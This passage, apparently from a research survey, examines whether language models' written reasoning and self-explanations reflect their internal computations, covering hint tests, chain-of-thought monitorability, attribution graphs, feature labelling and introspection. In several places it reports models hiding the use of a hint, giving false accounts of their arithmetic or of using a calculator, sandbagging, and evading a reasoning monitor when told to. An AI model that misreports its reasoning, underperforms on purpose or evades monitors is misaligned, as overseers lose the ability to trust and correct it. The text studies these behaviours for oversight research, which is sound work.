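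The results suggest a distinction that the hint test misses, between written reasoning that a model uses to reach its answer and written reasoning that it could have left out and still reached the same answer. The second kind may still be accurate, since a model can work something out internally and then describe that process correctly, but the answer does not depend on whether the description is correct.

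Written reasoning can also help a model compute an answer in ways that the words don't show. The model might use the extra tokens for computation that it doesn't write out, or encode information in its phrasing. Lanham and colleagues tested the first possibility by replacing the reasoning with dots, and the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly. To test the second, they had another model reword the reasoning, and accuracy barely changed. These results are evidence against both possibilities for a model from 2023, but they don't establish that later models behave the same way.

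One model may need written reasoning to answer a question that another can answer without it. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on addition, models depended less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. As models improve, more of the reasoning they write on any fixed set of questions is likely to have no effect on their answers.

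Zaman and Srivastava combined the two kinds of experiment to measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability that it then gives the hinted answer. Averaging over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right],$$

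$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took reasoning from the hinted run that didn't mention the hint and placed it after the same question without the hint. For the professor hint, this reasoning still made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models, so the arguments in the text accounted for some of the hint's effect. A reader would see those arguments but not the professor's opinion, which had led the model to write them.

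The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, reads Turpin and colleagues' experiment in a similar way. On this reading, the experiment refutes the idea that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If that idea were right, a change in the question that left the reasoning much the same should not have changed the answer. The question must therefore affect the answer by at least one other route, but it can also affect the answer through the reasoning.

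### When a model has to write

Transformers have to write text to carry out some computations. While a model processes one token, information passes up through the layers once, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because each layer can read only what the layer below computed at other positions. The model can do more steps in sequence by writing a token, which becomes input to the next pass. A model that needs a longer chain of steps than its layers allow therefore has to put something about the intermediate results into its text.

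METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested what follows from this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It began with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one option out of four. METR then added 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a record of a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email exchange in which the answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing out any reasoning. By this measure, the three clues it had copied from Anthropic's tests, including the leaked grading code, were trivial for every model.

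Difficult clues gave very different results from trivial ones. METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its working nor saying that it was using a clue.

That standard is more forgiving than the usual one. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because all the steps are there, even though the dream story is false. When METR checked only whether the models mentioned the clue, they did so unreliably, even when the clue was hard. A model that needs to write out its working to use a clue may still be dishonest about where that working came from.

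The written reasoning is enough for many purposes. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem and another model's response, but not the clue, and asked whether that model had really solved the problem. The o3 model identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly recognised 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

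### From faithfulness to monitorability

METR's detector needed only enough information to classify a response, not a complete account of its causes. OpenAI has built its own tests around this weaker requirement, which it calls monitorability. A model's reasoning is monitorable if a monitor, usually another model, can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor can fill in that fact and still follow it. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement for this kind of oversight, and hard or impossible to measure.

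Monitorability is easier to measure but still easy to get wrong. In one type of test, the researchers run each problem 30 times with a change to the prompt and 30 times without it. If the behaviour of interest appears in a share $\hat p_1$ of the first runs and $\hat p_0$ of the second, the estimated effect is

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0.$$

OpenAI originally scored the monitor on every problem where the estimated effect of the change was above zero. But even if the change has no effect, about half of the estimates will be above zero by chance. During one training run, the model largely stopped sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Its measured monitorability on a sandbagging test fell because the monitor was penalized for failing to detect sandbagging that wasn't there. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and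 the rest to score the monitor.

OpenAI does take seriously a later decline in monitorability, in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information and has more control over what it writes. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. These findings come mostly from such adversarial tests, and Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's other evaluations.

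OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is the argument from necessity again, and its strength depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure this for Astra as the length of task it can complete half the time with no written reasoning. The available benchmarks had too few long tasks to determine that length, so the researchers could only get an estimate by adding imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would score zero on them.

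## Traced computations compared with the model's own account

When a model works something out without writing down the steps, researchers have to look for them in its activations. The most developed way to do this for a single answer is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active while the model processed a prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one, and Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

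### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues traced computations through features instead of neurons. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the same outputs as the MLPs while using only a few features at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. People can label each feature by reading passages in which it is active.

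The replacement model is a rough copy. In tests on a small 18-layer model, its top choice of next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts, which the researchers had filtered to leave out easy ones. So for each prompt they study, they add a correction wherever the copy and the original differ. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which set how much information each position takes from the others. The copy then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the link between them is

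$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of the links that lead into it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the weak ones, and researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in the capital-city prompt, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals. For the swap that produced "Sacramento", they took the California features from a trace of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

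Šekrst and Geld consider this the best standard available. The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model, and a bad copy would tend to predict effects that never appear. They add that this reduces the problem of relying on a copy but doesn't remove it.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The trace shows the model using separate routes in parallel. On one route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has memorised the last-digit result, as many people have, and the estimate makes carrying unnecessary.

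The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, and it described the method that schools teach.

| | Trace of the answer | The model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A memorised result: 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Size of the sum | An estimate of about 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens |
| How they connect | Separate routes that meet at the end | The 1 from 15 carries into the tens |

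The traced computation and the model's own account roughly agree about the last digit but disagree about the carry. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features of either number, this shut down the last-digit route but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. This is good evidence that the model did not carry the 1, because carrying would have made its work on the tens depend on its work on the ones.

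The exact answers after these changes are harder to interpret. With the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. With the final 9 suppressed, the same pattern would give 92, but the model answered 91. The description in the table is better at predicting which parts of the computation a change will disturb than at predicting the resulting number.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it learned to do arithmetic through whatever weight adjustments made its answers more accurate, and nothing required its explanations to match its method. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes more generally that a self-explanation comes from a separate, later computation, which could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. That computation could also use the real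 cause and never mention it, and the transcript would look the same in both cases. The trace of 36 + 59 can't distinguish the two cases either, because it covers how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation.

The model also uses the last-digit feature in tasks that people wouldn't usually describe as sums. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

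The model's written account can also be right. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that Haiku had taken the square root of 64, as its reasoning implied. But when the user suggested no answer to the cosine problem, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace contained no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

### Planning a rhyme

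Lindsey and colleagues also found a reason that is easy to state. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, which suggests that it considered rhymes in advance rather than looking for one only when it reached the end of the line.

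When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features had also affected the words leading up to the rhyme by making the comparison with "like" more probable. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the lines ended with the added word. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some words. Šekrst and Geld discuss a later experiment in which researchers changed a planned rhyme by editing an English description of the activation.

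### Numbers on a helix

"It had already chosen the word" is an ordinary explanation of how someone wrote a line of verse. Other computations have a form that nobody would use in explaining themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models with six to eight billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number $a$ approximately as

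$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where the matrix $C$ places these nine terms in activation space. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair is a position on a circle, like a hand on a dial, that returns to its starting point every $T$ numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, which has the shape of a coiled spring.

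A model can add two numbers by turning the dials. To add 36 and 59, it turns the hand on the ten-position dial six places and then nine, which takes it once round and on to 5. It turns the hand on the hundred-position dial 36 places and then 59, which takes it to 95. The smaller dial gives the last digit, so even a blurred reading of the larger one would be enough to choose between 85 and 95. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm, and it involves no carrying.

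Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running GPT-J, one of the three models, on a sum with one wrong number and replacing its activation for that number with the formula's version of the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the full real activation and 3.09 for an ordinary polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, so a formula with nine terms captured most of what mattered for the sum, which is the kind of case the capacity argument does not account for.

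They also traced roughly where GPT-J does each step of the addition. Attention brings the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using a trigonometric identity, $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, but they couldn't isolate that step.

The helix and the routes in Haiku may be two descriptions of similar methods. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as more and less precise versions of the Clock algorithm, although some important ones, such as a feature for sums that begin with 9, don't fit on any of the circles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that uses circles to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

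### Deciding when to end a line

Many old emails and text files have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues one has to predict where each line ends. This is harder for a model than for a person looking at the page, because the model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. With the space before it and the full stop, the word needs ten characters. Only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

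Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions of activation space. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts apart, and a separate direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions. The model also represents the width of the earlier lines on a curve. Certain attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two.

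The model then has to compare the space remaining with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers could make Haiku keep or drop the line break by changing the activation in only those six dimensions, replacing it with the average for a different count. They also used their account to design an illusion with the string "@@", which can mark a place in records of code changes where the count should start again. The heads that count characters sometimes attend to "@@" instead of to the last line break. Inserting it into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

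"Helix" describes the curve only loosely. Gurnee and colleagues see a helix in three of the six dimensions and a more complicated twist in the other three. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's character counts from 20 to 300, but the helix accounted for only 18% of the variation. Removing it from the activations made little difference at ordinary line widths but increased errors on wide lines.

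### Expressible, but in other terms

Researchers described all these mechanisms in English, using diagrams and some mathematics. "It estimated the total and looked up the last digit" is short, largely true and in ordinary words, and it implies that disturbing the last digit won't change the estimate. So the reason for the answer 95 could be put into words, even though the model's own explanation was wrong.

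How much mathematics a description needs depends on what the reader wants to predict. A reader can predict nearly every line break from the sentence "The model keeps track of how full the line is and starts a new one when the next word won't fit." But predicting that "@@" could upset the count requires knowing about the attention heads.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the mismatch between step-by-step language and parallel computation is probably a lasting cause of false accounts. A model that computes in parallel but narrates one step after another will often misdescribe itself. A true account is still possible, because a sentence can describe two things that happen at once.

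These successes are a poor guide to how often a model's reasons can be stated, because people already have names for sums and line lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found their geometric approach straightforward for known quantities but expect it to be much harder for concepts that are hard to measure. Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes even with addition. From example passages alone, they mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 possible sums, but no such list of cases exists for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing a request.

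### Where the traces fail

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. The rest could have failed because the model's reasons can't be stated briefly, or because the tools are weak. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations present replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. An experienced researcher needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and more time for the interventions. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids some of this work by using the structure of the graphs to predict which steps of a model's written reasoning are wrong. This method detects errors but doesn't necessarily put their causes into words.

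The copy can also differ from the original. Newer copies match more closely than the one that agreed on half of its prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But a copy can match every output and still work differently. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this with a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, then uses a second layer to check that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but computed them directly from the inputs, without the middle step. Training penalises active features, and a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty, so training favours such shortcuts.

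The same post reports preliminary signs of this problem in two real language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Because this kind of error hides steps rather than inventing them, it casts little doubt on the Texas step, which the swap confirmed. But the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be partly a product of the transcoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one possible remedy, which is to train the copy to respond to small changes in its input as the original does.

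Some parts of a computation don't appear in the graph. The corrections that make the copy match the model have no interpretation, and they made up almost all of the computation on the scrambled words in one prompt that requested malicious software in scrambled spelling. Gurnee and colleagues didn't trace how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

The largest omission in the original method is attention, because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option (B), 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked that option as correct, but not how the model identified it as correct. In the cosine problem, the trace likewise shows Haiku working backwards from the user's answer but not why it attended to that answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature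 Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of the features that produce them.

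## Describing single features in words

The explanation of the Dallas answer depends on the names researchers gave to the features in the trace. If the "Texas" feature also responded to cowboy films, the explanation would be misleading even if every connection were traced correctly. Naming one feature is a much smaller task than explaining an answer, and researchers have had language models try it on millions of features. The results give some idea of how much of a model's state can be described in ordinary words.

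### How an autoencoder splits an activation

A model seems to represent far more properties than an activation has numbers, so the properties have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them, using a dictionary with many more features than an activation has numbers. For example, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B that has 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 numbers.

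The autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. From an activation $h$ it computes

$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i^\top h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $w_i$ is the direction that detects it, $\phi_i$ is the direction that it adds to the activation, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. The constants $b_i$ and $c$ are also learned. In the standard version, training minimises

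$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term of the training loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature activity, so usually fewer than 1% of the features are active at once. Neither term rewards a feature for making sense to people. Researchers hope that a network forced to rebuild activations from a few features will find features that match real properties.

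### How a feature gets its label

The autoencoder gives its features numbers instead of names. To describe one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and pick out the passages where the feature is most active. A language model reads these passages, with the active words marked, and writes a short description. Another model uses only the description to predict how active the feature is on each word of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity.

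*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which an automated system had labelled "third-person singular verbs". Suppose a test passage mentions an invented film, *Dad Hates Mondays*:

| Word | Real activity | Activity predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Dad | 0 | 0 |
| Hates | 8 | 8 |
| Mondays | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 8 |
| funny | 0 | 0 |

If $a_t$ and $p_t$ are the real and predicted activity on word $t$, with averages $\bar a = 1.6$ and $\bar p = 3.2$, the score is

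$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}} = \frac{38.4}{\sqrt{51.2 \times 76.8}} \approx 0.61.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Now suppose the passage reads "Dad Hates Mondays, a comedy". "Hates" is the only verb, so the predictions match perfectly and the same wrong label scores 1.

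Newer procedures try to avoid this by using more varied passages. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples texts from several levels of activity, including none, and asks for a description of at most 20 words. A model then predicts the level for each of 50 other texts. Some systems need no passages to describe a new feature. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe features from their directions alone.

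### Early labels and why they failed

Researchers first tried this procedure on single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and then score its own descriptions. They reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. They suggested that some neurons might respond to many different concepts, or to one that people don't understand or have no word for.

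Even descriptions with high scores were often wrong about when a neuron was active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active for only 64% of the words that fitted its description, and only half of the words that activated it fitted the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday.

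The original score used just ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that it turns up among the five random ones is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005,$$

so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

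Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons did what their labels suggested. In one task, the model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". The researchers set neurons with labels about places to the values they had when the prompt named a different country. If these neurons carried information about the country, the answer should have changed to the other country's capital. On most of the tasks, neurons chosen by label had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by their measured activity on the relevant words produced a much larger effect, so the model did have neurons that carried the information, but the labels were a poor guide to them.

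### What current labels achieve

Features from sparse autoencoders tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, so they should be easier to describe. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 for a small research model, depending on the collection of text. But when the researchers drew a new random sample of passages from the same collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average is therefore fairly stable, but a high score for a single feature is weak evidence that its label is right.

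A good score doesn't establish that a feature's label describes something the model has learned. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders scored about as well on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, as on trained networks. This is possible because even a random network carries information about the word it is reading, and a feature that picks out one word is easy to describe.

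A stricter test is to write new text that should activate the feature if the label is right. In *SAEExplainer*, text written to fit "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate the feature, while text with "Hates" in a film title activated it strongly. *SAGE* (2025) automates this test in a loop where language models propose a label, write test passages, check the feature's activity and revise the label.

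Kim and colleagues estimated how many of all 16,384 Gemma features had good labels. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting roughly a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. They found that 45% to 51% of the features had good labels, and about 43% to 46% responded to passages with no visible common pattern. The second figure depends heavily on the classifier. Among the features sorted by hand, only about a fifth to a quarter had no visible pattern, though those features were not a random sample. Roughly half of all the features probably had good labels, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

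Even a good label of this kind describes only when a feature is active. That supports a content claim, but a role claim needs evidence of what the feature does next. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for this evidence in the weights by multiplying each feature's writing direction by the table that turns the model's final activation into scores for words. One Gemma feature, for example, raises the scores of "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In two Gemma models, about a quarter of the features raised the scores of a coherent group of words like this, though the proportion depends on the thresholds used. In at least 88% of cases in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing such a feature changed the expected word's score more than removing a comparison feature did. These features support a short role claim, such as "it makes words about cold more likely".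 The others may work by influencing later layers, which takes more tracing to describe.

A feature can also have a clear label but little effect on the model's answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Removing one of these made the model less confident of that name, but with fifteen removed at once, it was still right on 98% of prompts. The features most selective for a name tended to have the least effect on the answer. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the removed features, so this doesn't prove that they normally do nothing. But the labels alone don't show how much each feature mattered.

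### What labels leave out

Labels apply only to the part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs. The remainder, $h - \hat h$, may include something that affects the answer. Munigety's autoencoder recovered 99.7% of the variation among activations, but it only had to handle one kind of sentence. The fifteen name features accounted for just 31% of the variation, so even a nearly complete reconstruction can consist mostly of features whose role in the task is unclear.

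A feature that nobody can name may have a more ordinary explanation than a reason that can't be put into words. The reader may have missed the pattern. In Kim and colleagues' study, a researcher rejected the suggested label "missing" for a feature after finding few matches, but a closer look showed that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". The feature may also be a product of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Frequent features with clear meanings are the most likely to return, so a rare feature with no visible pattern may not be a unit that the model uses.

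Many labels are true but too broad to identify a feature. McCann reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels among them. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, in two models and at many different layers. The experts recorded in separate notes that some of these responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing. After reading a label, a person would still have to choose among about seven features on average. Huang and colleagues found similar vagueness in GPT-4's descriptions, more than 30% of which contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. They suggest that it might be better to write labels in a programming language, which would make them more precise but harder for most people to read.

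Longer labels would fix some of this, but the features that account for most of the activity may be slightly harder to describe than the rest. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested labels from more than 600 autoencoders by having a model use them to rank three passages by a feature's activity. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the others. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The difference is small, but mistakes about dominant features distort more of the overall description of the model's activity.

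Labels that describe each feature on its own also leave out relations between features. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. A reader who saw only the first label would wrongly expect the feature to respond to "state". Barez and colleagues describe a similar feature for words starting with S that does not respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds to that word instead.

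Two features with different labels can also do nearly the same thing. In one of Zhang and Wang's autoencoders, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but they wrote to the activation in similar directions. Adding either direction to the model's activations in a set of prompts made the word "aim" more likely. The labels correctly describe the features' different triggers, but they don't show how similar the effects are.

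### Concepts without a word

Some unnamed features may still stand for real concepts that people have never needed a word for. Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining words for such concepts and teaching them to the model. To teach a word, they add one entry to the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, then train only that entry on examples of the concept. In their first trials, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied.

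In the later experiments in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the researchers used this method for concepts including flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each new word meant. The model defined the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether it produced the behaviour the word stood for. This is a better test than judging whether the definition sounds right, because a plausible definition may not produce the behaviour.

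However, passing the test doesn't guarantee that people can use the definition. Some definitions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that affect the model in the right way but that people see as unrelated to the concept. The experiments also mostly covered concepts that people can already describe, such as flattery, so they are weak evidence about those that English has no phrase for.

The chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite, published by Schut and colleagues in 2023, comes closer to such a case. The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's own games captured better than human games did. After lessons on these concepts, all four grandmasters did better on new positions than they had on similar ones before. With so few players, the researchers can't rule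 out that practice alone accounted for some of the gain, but the results suggest that people can learn at least part of a concept that nobody has defined.

Until players can use a shared word for a chess concept to argue about whether a new position is an example of it, it is more accurate to call the concept teachable than to say that anyone has stated it. The grandmasters showed their understanding by choosing moves, and a player could choose the right moves by following a cruder rule that happened to fit the test positions. Arguing about new positions would help to expose the difference. The concepts may lack only names, since people can learn a word by example and still explain things with it. Hardly anyone learns "turquoise" from a definition, yet "she chose the turquoise one" is a good explanation.

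If the players settled on a word for the concept, they could say that AlphaZero gave up a pawn for the sake of it, and other trained players could use that statement to predict its moves in other positions. A grandmaster may be willing to study a few positions to learn one concept, but learning 7,000 unnamed features, at only ten passages each, would mean studying 70,000 passages for a single layer of one model.

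## Experiments on introspection

We usually learn a person's reasons by asking, although psychologists have known for decades that the answers can be wrong. Researchers now ask language models about themselves too, and they have a large advantage because they can change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes.

### What people can report about themselves

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case against self-reports in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were actually identical. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour,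 so they explain it using common beliefs about what usually causes it, and an onlooker with the same beliefs would give the same explanation.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that tests like this can ask participants for something they had no way to know. Researchers found the effect of position by comparing many shoppers' choices, but each shopper had made only one. The objection also applies to the hint experiments on language models, where researchers compared answers with and without the hint but the model saw only one version of the question.

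This objection is weaker against choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, many explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a detail found only in the face they had rejected.

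K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a self-report depends on the question. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 aloud can accurately report "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", because they are attending to those numbers. If an experimenter asks why they split 17 into 10 and 7, they may have to guess. This is close to the distinction between content claims and role claims. Most experiments on models have tested content claims.

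### Concept injection

A psychologist can't place a chosen thought in someone's head and ask whether they notice it. In a language model this is possible, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test Anthropic's Claude models. For the concept "bread", the procedure is:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activation at one layer just before it replies.
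2. Subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. The remainder, $v$, stands for bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model reads the question and answers, add $v$ to the residual stream at the same layer, with some strength $\alpha$, so that $h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$.
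5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and identifies it correctly.

The order in step 5 matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. The yes-or-no question matters too. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write the word, so a model asked what it was thinking about could answer "bread" without having recognised anything. But there is no obvious reason why a bread vector should make it say that it detects an injection.

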